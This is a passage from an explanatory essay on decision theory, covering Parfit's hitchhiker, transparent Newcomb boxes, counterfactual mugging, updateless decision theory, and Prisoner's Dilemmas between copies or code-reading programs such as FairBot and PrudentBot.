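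Yudkowsky concedes that the outcome on a real desert road depends partly on what the traveller would do and partly on what she believes and how readily she blushes, so the problem is only partly decision-determined. He calls this "decision-contamination". He adds that if people could deceive themselves about what they will do, a wise driver would ignore those beliefs and look for other signs.

The concession weakens one of the two conclusions people draw from the story. A CDT agent still leaves out something that affects how others treat her, but an honest payer may not have the most profitable disposition, since a self-deceiver may do slightly better.

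### Seeing the million before choosing

Gibbard and Harper described a variation on Newcomb's problem in which the subject opens the closed box and sees its contents before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. In their story, a million people have played, 10,000 found $1,000,000, and only 100 of those also took the $1,000. The other 9,900 explained that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires.

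Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which both boxes are transparent. They point out that it is equivalent to Parfit's problem with a payment of $1,000, as the payoffs below show. (The desert column counts being left behind as $0.)

| | Desert | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rescued, or sees a full box, and gives up the $1,000** | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Rescued, or sees a full box, and keeps or takes the $1,000** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
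| **Left behind, or sees an empty box and takes the $1,000** | $0 | $1,000 |

Each payoff in the right-hand column is $1,000 higher than the one beside it, which doesn't change which option is better. In both problems, people who would give up the $1,000 do better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.025% of the time.

Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is due to framing, since we picture a death in the desert in one story and money left on a table in the other. Cheating the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. This conclusion seems hasty, because gratitude and honesty are real reasons to pay the driver, and nobody owes the predictor anything. Someone who would pay the driver for those reasons can consistently take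 both boxes.

The transparent version also has to specify what the predictor forecasts. Suppose she fills the box if and only if she expects you to leave the $1,000. A contrary person could plan to leave it only when the other box is empty, and then any forecast would be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues describe two solutions. One is to ban such plans. The other, which they and Yudkowsky and Soares adopt, is to have the predictor forecast only what you would do on seeing a full box. The forecast then depends on your decision rule, and the contrary person cannot make it false.

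This wording also prevents a problem with someone who takes the $1,000 only when the other box is empty. She would make either forecast come true, so under the looser wording, a predictor could leave that box empty every time and never be wrong.

### Is it absurd to leave the thousand?

Gibbard and Harper used their variation to challenge the "why ain't you rich?" argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If the argument is good there, it should be equally good in their variation, where following it would mean passing up $1,000 after already getting the million. They found this absurd and concluded that the argument must be flawed in both cases.

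Yudkowsky accepts that neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would leave the $1,000, but he asks by what standard leaving it is absurd. Gibbard and Harper judged the millionaires by the two existing theories and by how the choice felt to them. Abby, with her quirk about four options, also found the better lottery ticket absurd. Yudkowsky argues that if we reject any new theory whose choices look wrong by our current one, we can never change theories. He says we should instead use our current beliefs about the world to work out what happens to people who follow each rule.

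He thinks we can correct some intuitions with others, but not that we should ignore intuitions. His example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of gambles is a 34% chance of playing the first pair, so the two preferences are inconsistent. Some people change their minds when they see this.

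He hopes the principle that a prudent person shouldn't pay to have fewer options will do the same for a CDT agent. Before the forecast, a CDT agent would pay to lose the option of taking the $1,000. But she can reply that she would pay because losing the option changes what the predictor does, not because she expects to misuse it.

Yudkowsky also gives a version with higher stakes, in which a black hole is heading for Earth. Box A holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and closed box B holds either nothing or a device with a 99% chance. He expects some people who call themselves CDT agents to be tempted to take only box B. But if box B is transparent, the example instead makes taking both more tempting, because leaving the weaker device behind looks worse than leaving $1,000 did. If you can see the better device, taking it alone gives Earth a 99% chance, and taking both gives it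 99.05% if the devices work independently.

I think Yudkowsky is right that a feeling of absurdity can't settle the matter, since the two sides find different things absurd. But his own test, which compares how people who follow different rules fare, isn't neutral either, because Rachel would say that a woman looking at a full box is choosing between acts, not rules.

### What a TDT agent does after seeing the outcome

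It is hard to say whether a TDT agent pays the driver. Her choice depends on whether she holds "I am already in town" fixed while she compares the outputs her computation might return, and Yudkowsky's 2010 paper doesn't settle this. The paper gives the procedure only informally, and Yudkowsky postpones the formal version because he wants to add further steps.

If she holds it fixed, she refuses to pay the $100 reward, because paying leaves her with $999,900 and refusing leaves her with $1,000,000. An agent who exactly matched the earlier table's entry for TDT would take both transparent boxes for the same reason.

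Now suppose she lets the rescue vary with the output. She imagines her computation returning "refuse", follows the arrow from it to the driver's forecast, and sees that she would still be in the desert, so she pays. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes TDT in this way and says that the agent pays "even without the updateless feature". This fits Yudkowsky's 2010 aim that a TDT agent match Gloria on any decision-determined problem she fully understood. He therefore meant the agent to pay, but the procedure as he stated it doesn't guarantee that she will.

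Letting the rescue vary works well if the driver never errs. If he sometimes does, the agent also has to decide what to infer about him from her safe arrival. Suppose that whether he errs on this occasion doesn't depend on what she would do. Her reasoning then confirms whichever choice she is already sure she will make. If she is sure that she will pay, she infers that he read her correctly and would have caught her if she had been a refuser, so she pays. If she is sure that she will refuse, she infers that he misread her. He would then have mistaken her for a refuser if she had been a payer, and left her to die, so she refuses.

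An updateless agent avoids this circle because she keeps using the driver's accuracy as she judged it beforehand. Fiona, the FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares' examples, reasons in this way. She has one node for what she does on seeing a full box and another for what she does on seeing an empty one. When she sees a full box, she learns which node to set, but she doesn't discard the possibility of an empty box. Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes if the million isn't there. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she compares

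leave the $1,000: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q

take the $1,000: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q.

She would take both boxes when the million is missing, so q is 1 and the totals are $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it. She therefore leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million.

According to MacDermott and colleagues, to act as she would have bound herself to act, an agent must choose a decision rule instead of a single act and stop conditioning on what she has seen. The first change alone doesn't help. An updateless CDT agent makes both changes and leaves the $1,000, so this case doesn't require the idea of a shared computation.

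Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the thousand, which are also arguments for not updating. The first is that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves in advance to leave it, and that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should be rational to act as though you had.

Their second argument is that a rational agent shouldn't expect to be harmed by information. An EDT agent, unlike Fiona, would pay for a blindfold so that she couldn't see whether the box was full. If the predictor then forecast her blindfolded choice, she would average $990,000 instead of $11,000, so the blindfold would be worth up to $979,000 to her.

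Their third argument is that agents who leave the thousand end up richer. They suggest it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she learned the correct theory and did worse as a result.

Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess are not persuaded. They accept that a CDT agent would change her rule only for future problems, and they see nothing irrational in that. The argument from binding oneself is unlikely to persuade them, because a binding promise made in the desert causes the rescue and paying in town does not. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the first two arguments get their force from the third.

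## Counterfactual mugging: paying on a coin toss already lost

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a predictor you know to be honest tells you that she has just tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, and she asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, she would have predicted whether you would pay after tails, and given you $10,000 if so. Parfit's hitchhiker gets home because she is someone who would pay, but here you get nothing for paying once the coin has landed tails.

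Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. You will never meet the predictor again, so you have no reputation to build. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, it landed tails in practically all of them, and no copy of you is collecting the $10,000 elsewhere.

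### What paying is worth before and after the toss

| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would pay after tails** | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| **Would refuse after tails** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Payers average ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Once you have seen tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

These figures leave a lot of room for error. Paying is the better plan beforehand unless the chance of tails is above 10,000/10,100, or about 99%. With a fair coin, it is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. The dispute is therefore about whether someone who has seen tails should still include heads in the average, rather than about the odds.

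Once they see that they have lost the toss, CDT and EDT agents stop averaging over both outcomes and refuse to pay. With enough warning, both would have wanted to commit to paying. Nesov suggests a contract under which you lose $1,000 to a third party if you refuse, and either agent would have paid up to $4,950 for such a contract. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two agents differ in how late they would sign. If the predictor works from a copy of the agent, a CDT agent signs only before the copy is made, because afterwards her signature can't affect what the copy does. An EDT agent signs at any time until she sees the coin, provided she regards her own choice as evidence about the copy's.

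*Counterfactual mugging*, an older LessWrong wiki page, calls TDT's answer undefined. The steps that a TDT agent follows in Newcomb's problem suggest that she refuses. Setting her output to "pay" changes the forecast, but the forecast affects her money only if the coin landed heads, and she knows that it didn't. In the desert, she could avoid this problem by letting the rescue vary with her output, but here the coin would have landed tails whatever her calculation returned. Yudkowsky argued that she should pay if the game recurs, since paying improves her chances of $10,000 in the next round, but a CDT agent would pay for that reason too.

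An agent who updates might still pay if she suspects she is a simulation used to make the forecast. Suppose the predictor runs a simulation that hears the same words a real person would hear. Someone who hears "tails" then can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is real, paying costs her $100. If she is the simulation, paying causes the real person to get $10,000. With a 50% chance of each, paying is again worth $4,950 on average, and according to LessWrong, CDT and EDT agents who reason like this can match UDT. But the argument requires the simulation to care about how much money the real person gets, and it fails if the predictor can predict her choice without simulating anyone.

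### How a UDT agent arrives at "pay"

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asks how an agent that is a computer program should decide. The agent has access to its own source code, S, and to a string, X, containing everything it remembers and perceives. It must return another string, Y, as its decision. The world is also a program, which runs S at some point, and the agent may be unsure which of several programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, the world is. Choosing Y determines how each of these programs continues after it runs S on X. It also determines what happens wherever someone runs different code that always gives the same answers as S, as a predictor might.

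The agent doesn't update as a separate step. When X arrives, she can ignore any world where her answer to X would change nothing, but she doesn't set that world's probability to zero.

McAllister writes the rule out with every symbol defined. Let E be a complete history of all the candidate worlds and U(E) its value. Let M(X, Y, E) be the probability that E would come about if the agent answered Y to the input X. Wei Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, returns the Y that maximises

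Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible histories. His revised version, UDT 1.1, finds the policy f that maximises

Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

and then returns f(X). Wei Dai attributes the probabilities M to a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works.

If the agent values each world separately, and knows how each would run once she had fixed her policy, the second sum reduces to

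EU(f) = Σ P(w) · U(w, f)

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w and U(w, f) is the value of that world under policy f. P(w) stays the same whatever she goes on to observe.

In Wei Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. If her policy is to pay, she ends with nothing if she loses the toss and $10,100 if she wins, an average of $5,050. If her policy is to refuse, she ends with $100 either way. She therefore pays, even though she knows she has lost the toss. She would pay even if she weren't sure that the forecast matched her choice, as long as choosing to pay made a forecast of "pay" more likely by over one percentage point.

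### Two answers that have to match

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ when an agent has to coordinate with herself. In LessWrong's example, somebody tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets her choose either $10 or $20. They also simulate what she would have chosen on seeing the other side, and they pay her nothing if the two answers differ. She should obviously say "$20" whichever side she sees.

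A UDT 1.0 agent who sees heads chooses only her answer to heads. Suppose she treats her two answers as independent and gives probability q to answering "$20" after tails. Saying "$20" is then worth 20q and saying "$10" is worth 10(1 − q), so she says "$10" whenever q is below one third. If, on seeing tails, she gives the same low probability to answering "$20" after heads, she says "$10" in both cases and gets half of what she could have had.

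She can also end up with nothing because her two answers don't match. Suppose her prior gives a 90% chance that she says "$20" after heads and a 10% chance that she says it after tails. If she sees heads, she expects that she would have said "$10" after tails, so she says "$10" to match. If she sees tails, she expects that she would have said "$20" after heads, so she says "$20".

A UDT 1.1 agent compares complete policies:

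| Answer after heads | Answer after tails | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |

She picks the policy in the top row before looking at the coin, then follows it when she answers. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *UDT1.01*, Wei Dai explains that he had assumed choosing each output well would somehow produce the best policy.

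The fault appears only when the agent gets different inputs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent who must choose between a red and a green button twice, with her memory of the first press wiped in between. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If she knows which attempt she is on, UDT 1.0 can lead her to press red. If she can't tell the attempts apart, UDT 1.0 picks a single output for both, and she presses green.

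UDT 1.1 fixes the fault, but it has to compare every possible policy. With 20 possible inputs and two possible answers to each, there are already 1,048,576 of them. Demski and colleagues think it isn't feasible for a powerful agent to choose all its responses in one big calculation, so they see more promise in UDT 1.0, despite its fault.

### Payoffs that depend on observations never made

An agent who wins $10,000 after heads wins it because of how she would have responded to tails. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* treats this as widening the class of fair problems. A problem is fair for a TDT agent who updates if her payoff depends only on what she does given the observations she actually gets, whereas an updateless agent's payoff can also depend on what she would do given observations she doesn't get.

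The limits of this wider class are harder to state. Yudkowsky and Soares call it unfair to pay people for what they would do in another problem they never face. After heads, the winner is paid for what she would do after tails, though she is never asked for $100. The game is therefore fair only if heads and tails belong to a single problem. They do if the problem begins before the toss, but someone who has just seen tails may think her problem begins after it.

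Daniel Hintze compared the theories over a range of such problems in *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014). In his sense, one theory dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and also on some where the other does badly. He argued that TDT dominates both CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates TDT. The main cases discussed so far fit that ranking:

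| | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | both boxes | closed box only | closed box only | closed box only |
| **Chewing gum** | chews | abstains | chews | chews |
| **Parfit's hitchhiker** | refuses | refuses | pays, as Yudkowsky meant it to | pays |
| **Counterfactual mugging** | refuses | refuses | refuses, if she holds tails fixed | pays |

Hintze judges a decision theory by the expected value it gives an agent who has not yet entered the problem. A CDT agent who has seen tails can accept the resulting ranking of theories and still ask why expected value should be measured before the problem begins.

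### The case for paying

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if she would sometimes commit in advance to a different choice from the one she makes when the time comes. LessWrong compares CDT and EDT agents with impatient people, who may value $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, but much prefer the $200 if both dates are a year later. The comparison is a little unfair, because an agent who refuses to pay the predictor has learned how the coin landed, while impatient people change their preference without learning anything new.

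Still, a good plan already takes account of what one might learn. Demski and colleagues show when updating is harmless by splitting the expected value of a policy over the possible observations *o*:

E(u | f) = Σ P(o | f) · E(u | f, o)

If an agent's response to tails affected only the tails term, she would lose nothing by waiting until she saw tails and maximising that term alone. In counterfactual mugging, her response to tails also changes the heads term by ½ × $10,000, or $5,000, but an agent who updates on seeing tails drops that term before she chooses.

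A commenter on Nesov's post made the same point with a story. The predictor apologises to you and explains that she would have given you $10,000, but you refused to pay $100 when she simulated asking you for it. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, which means paying when asked. Someone who pays after the coin lands tails also has a regret, but only over losing $100.

Demski and colleagues turn the argument from consistency into theorems about agents who can rewrite themselves. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent who has them never wants to change them in her later selves. The proof for UDT 1.1 is short. Any policy that involves self-modification can be replaced with one that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify herself. They find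 this unsatisfying because one calculation has fixed everything, which leaves the agent no later self to trust.

Their main theorem for UDT 1.0 comes closer to what they want. In it, the agent knows that her later self will follow UDT 1.0, but she doesn't know what that self will choose. The proof needs five assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes only one response. Another is that she values her later choice at least as highly as if she had already worked out what it would be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their proofs sketches, and even if the proofs hold, the conclusion is modest, because an agent can be content with a bad rule, as the strict alphabetiser is.

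Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) had already described cases in which standard decision theory leads agents who can't bind themselves, choice by choice, to disaster. They held that this doesn't count against a rule if it happens only to such agents. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) suggests rejecting that defence. If Meacham is right, a CDT agent can't excuse her refusal to pay in counterfactual mugging by saying she had no way to commit to paying before the toss.

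Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, has an agent follow the strategy with the highest expected value according to her initial beliefs. This is close to UDT but does not involve programs. It has a causal and an evidential version, so one can accept it without taking a view on what depends on a computation's output.

Demski has since defended UDT on other grounds. Many people think UDT and CDT needn't conflict, because UDT answers a question about policies and CDT answers one about acts. Demski thinks this reconciliation is too easy. He treats a decision problem as a test of a decision rule. The test may run the rule at several points, including imaginary ones, but may not inspect its code, and the rule's score is its average result. A rule that returns "pay" scores higher in counterfactual mugging. This won't persuade someone who refuses to pay, because she denies that the average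 is the right score.

His other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another. CDT does this when it tells her to seek a contract before the toss and to regret it afterwards. But he allows that an agent might care specifically about what happens in the actual world, in which case refusing to pay needn't defeat any of her purposes.

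In a symmetrical version of the game, the argument for paying doesn't rely on averaging over heads and tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and afterwards she pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other side. People who always pay gain $9,900 either way, and people who always refuse gain nothing. This is a good reason to care how one would have responded to the other side, but a weaker reason to pay Nesov's predictor, who gives payers nothing after tails. A person who cares only about the actual world can pay in the symmetrical game and refuse in Nesov's.

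### The case for refusing

People who refuse to pay point out that the coin didn't land heads. The $4,950 average gain comes entirely from the heads case, which the person facing the predictor knows didn't happen. The argument that payers do better on average assumes that this case should still count, which is exactly what she doubts. A defender of UDT can reply that she has assumed the opposite. Neither has an argument that the other must accept, though she can at least say that paying will leave her $100 poorer and benefit nobody she believes to exist.

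People's intuitions about whether to pay depend on how the case is described. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if the predictor were a regular part of their world and often made such offers. That may only show that people think paying makes sense when they expect to play again.

One of Nesov's commenters offered an everyday version. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Several people agreed that you owe Bob his $100. But Bob is a friend who spent his own money for you and might do so again, while the predictor has lost nothing. Other commenters raised the predictor's demand from $100 to as many as 15 murders, and at least one said he would commit them. A policy that looked best beforehand can also require its follower to accept certain death.

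### Which prior, and from when

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* examines where the 50% in the calculation comes from. A person gets it by imagining herself just before the toss, but she has been in many earlier states of knowledge, and UDT needs one of them as its prior. CDT and EDT need only her present beliefs. Demski considers this extra requirement a real drawback of UDT.

The choice of prior can change whether an agent should pay. A commenter invented another predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Nesov's predictor otherwise, and that both forecast the same response. Payers then average $4,950(1 − p) and refusers average $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. (One commenter got 9/29, or 31%, because he put the payment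 at $1,000.) A UDT agent must still include No-mega in this calculation after she has met Nesov's predictor. Another commenter replied that No-mega is no more likely than a further predictor who rewards payers, so the two cancel out. That may be true, but the agent's answer then depends on a claim about the prior.

How much information the prior should already include also depends on what the predictor does. Demski and colleagues consider a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely, and let the agent watch some practice tosses. The predictor asks her for $10 if the next toss goes against her and offers her $100 if it doesn't.

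- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses she actually saw, the agent should use them. She should pay if the chance of losing is below 10/11. After ten losing tosses out of ten, that chance is 11/12, so she should refuse.
- If the predictor pays the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses she might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay every time.

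So a UDT agent should update on the practice tosses when the predictor does, and not otherwise.

The problem is worse when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the millionth digit of π is odd. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit gives this a 50% chance, while someone who has is certain. A UDT agent's choice therefore depends on which calculations her prior already includes. If it includes all of them, she refuses whenever the predictor asks, but if it includes none, it may be a very poor guide. Demski and colleagues note that a reasoner who learns mathematics gradually can start with almost any beliefs, and they call such a prior "terrible". They want the agent to act as if she had updated whenever that benefits her, but they don't yet know how to guarantee it. Fixing the policy very early also gives agents a reason to race to commit before they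 learn about one another.

### People who care about their own future

Wei Dai himself later doubted whether UDT suits human beings. The utility function in his theory takes the histories of whole worlds as input, so it can assign value to somebody's having $10,000 but can't mark any person in those histories as *me*. Demski and colleagues make a similar point by comparing UDT to a utilitarian who maximises the welfare of all her possible selves.

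Most people seem to care about their own future in particular. Before the toss, such a person wants to be someone who would pay, because she might be about to see heads. After tails, the winner she might have been is somebody else to her, and she has little more reason to give up $100 for that winner than for a stranger. She would have signed a contract to pay before the toss but refuses afterward, without miscalculating either time, because what she cares about changes when she learns which outcome she is in. Wei Dai suggests that this is one reason UDT's recommendations look bizarre to many people. He is unsure whether such values are justified, and he thinks they are probably irrelevant or undesirable in artificial agents.

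Wei Dai raises another difficulty with applying the theory to people. His original agent could read its own source code, so it could treat its decision as a mathematical problem and ask what else depended on the answer. People can't do this. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he asks how they should reason about the correlation between their own decisions and other people's. He knew of no definitive solution, though he had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then.

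## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy or a readable program

The simplest case of correlated decisions is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. You and the copy each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect, and each of you cares only about your own payoff. The first number in each pair is your payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
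|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two deterministic programs that have the same code and know it. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 2 each. If both programs also receive the same inputs, they must make the same choice. Nobody in this game predicts choices or awards prizes, so a defector who gets 1 can't attribute the result to a predictor that rewards irrationality.

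### Why a CDT agent defects against her copy

A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability q to her copy cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2q to her, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q, so she and her copy both defect and get 1 each.

TDT, UDT and FDT agents all cooperate with a copy. Each agent treats both players' choices as depending on the output of one calculation, just as she treats the forecast and her own act in Newcomb's problem. She gets 2 if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect". An EDT agent also cooperates, because her own choice is conclusive evidence of her copy's.

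Critics of CDT object that a CDT agent bases her choice on payoffs she knows she can't get, since exact copies never end up with 3 and 0. She can reply that she never expected to get 3. She expects her copy to defect, and if it does, cooperating would lower her payoff from 1 to 0. But this reply holds the copy's choice fixed while varying her own, which her critics reject.

In counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent could decide to pay because she might be a simulation. Similar uncertainty about which copy she is doesn't give her a reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because either way she cares only about her own payoff, and defecting still looks better by 1.

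As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent will change her rule only if she can do so early enough. If she can rewrite herself before someone copies her, she will make herself cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. After the copying, neither copy will rewrite itself to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a programmer who could edit just one copy at that point should make it defect, which would earn it a payoff of 3. A CDT agent chooses as if she were that programmer, even though her copy will make the same edit she does.

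An updateless CDT agent also defects, since her policy doesn't physically cause her copy's policy. MacDermott and colleagues point out that declining to update makes no difference here, because the players observe nothing before they choose. An FDT agent cooperates because she imagines the shared source code producing a different policy wherever it runs, including in her copy.

### Superrationality

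The argument for cooperating is much older than TDT. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Rapoport, who made it in the 1960s. As Howard later explained it, each player knows that the other is fully rational and in the same situation, so she expects the other to reach the same conclusion, as two good students would when doing the same sum. The players then get either 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" and thought that knowing the other player had similar abilities was enough to justify it.

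A CDT agent can accept that two rational players will choose alike, but she thinks they will both defect. Symmetry leads to cooperation only if each player also treats the other's conclusion as depending on her own, which CDT rules out.

Hofstadter's claim about similar abilities is weaker still. Professional philosophers have similar training and have thought hard about Newcomb's problem, but still disagree about it. Someone who knows only that her opponent is as clever as she is has little reason to expect them both to reach the same answer.

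### How alike the players must be

Suppose the other player matches your choice with probability p, whichever choice you make. Cooperating is then worth

2p

and defecting is worth

p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p.

The two expected values are equal at p = 0.75, so cooperating is better if the other player matches you more than 75% of the time. At 80%, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4; at 90%, they are worth 1.8 and 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an artificial agent playing against its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its choice 90% of the time.

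The threshold equals the gap between the best and worst payoffs, divided by the sum of that gap and the amount by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Here that is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If each player can instead either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for herself, the gap is $1,001,000, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by $999,000, and the threshold falls to 50.05%, the same as in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma *is* a Newcomb problem. With these stakes the payoffs are identical, and the other player's choice takes the place of the forecast.

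A high rate of matching doesn't by itself justify cooperating, just as a predictor's good overall record doesn't by itself justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Two strangers who each independently cooperate 90% of the time will match in 82% of their games, but each would still do better by defecting.

A TDT agent also considers why the players' choices are correlated. If two sisters tend to choose alike only because they inherited the same temperament, their case resembles Newcomb's Soda, and a sister who follows TDT would defect. She cooperates only to the extent that the other player's choice depends on the same reasoning as hers, and it is hard to know how far that is true of any two people. Even exact copies can diverge if they receive different inputs. For example, a copy who learns that the other has already chosen knows something the other didn't, and may reason differently.

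### Programs that read each other's code

Players who aren't alike can still cooperate if each can check what the other will do. Programs can do this by reading each other's code.

The crudest method is for a program to cooperate only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Several earlier writers described such a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and anyone who replaces hers with a different program gets at most 1. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a harmless comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect.

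A program could instead predict the other's move by running its code. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program they call FairBot. It searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each decision seems to require the other to be made first.

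His proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if Peano Arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then it is true" about some statement, then it can prove the statement itself. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove that conditional only for statements it can already prove, which is surprising because one might expect it to do so for every statement.

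Let F and G be two FairBots, perhaps written by different people in different programming languages. The argument runs as follows.

1. G's code guarantees that if there is a proof that F cooperates, G cooperates.
2. F's code guarantees that if there is a proof that G cooperates, F cooperates.
3. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. Then there is a proof that F does and a proof that G does, so by steps 1 and 2 both cooperate.
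4. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, since it uses only the code of the two programs. It can therefore prove "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that both cooperate.
6. F and G each find the proof they need, and they cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate, though mutual defection might seem just as consistent, because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. If a program instead defected when it could prove that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would show that two such programs defect.

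A defector can't exploit FairBot. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program cooperates. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves nothing false, the other program then does cooperate, so FairBot never gets 0. Against a program that always defects, there is no such proof, so FairBot defects and gets 1.

FairBot earns 2 by cooperating with a program that always cooperates, when it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

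The second proof needs the extra axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Showing that FairBot defects against a defector requires ruling out a proof that the defector cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it has no such false proofs.

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against FairBot | Against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
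| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but it isn't the best program against every opponent. For example, a program might cooperate only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with unconditional cooperators. That program would cooperate with FairBot but defect against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues found several similar obstacles to defining a best program.

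These results give TDT and UDT less support than they might seem to. Submitting a program for another program to read physically affects how the other program responds. A CDT agent who expected to meet FairBot would therefore be happy to submit FairBot herself. She has trouble only when she must choose after the other player has read her code.

Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers versions of FairBot that search only proofs up to length k, and concludes that two of them cooperate if k is large enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists how large k must be as an open problem. He adds that, for any specific proof system, someone still has to show that one of the theorem's conditions holds. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency,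 and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since produced computer-checked proofs about such programs, some of which depend on open questions about proof length.

Levine also describes a way to keep programs from simulating each other forever. Each program usually runs the other's code and responds to the result, but with some small probability it acts without running anything. If that probability is 1%, a chain of simulations ends after 100 steps on average. If the programs cooperate whenever they skip the simulation, and otherwise copy the other's simulated move, both cooperate.

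### Asking what follows from an impossible output

An FDT agent playing against her copy asks what would happen if her calculation returned "defect". But her calculation is a fixed program that returns "cooperate", so she is asking what would follow from a logical impossibility, like asking what would happen if 123 times 456 were 56,089. Ordinary logic can't help her, because anything follows from a contradiction, so even "if my program returned 'defect', I would get a million" counts as true.

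People do seem able to reason about some impossibilities. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives an example from computer science. Many researchers suspect that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if no such problems existed, and what we imagine would still make sense if someone proved that they do exist. But nobody has turned this ability into a method an agent could use to make decisions.

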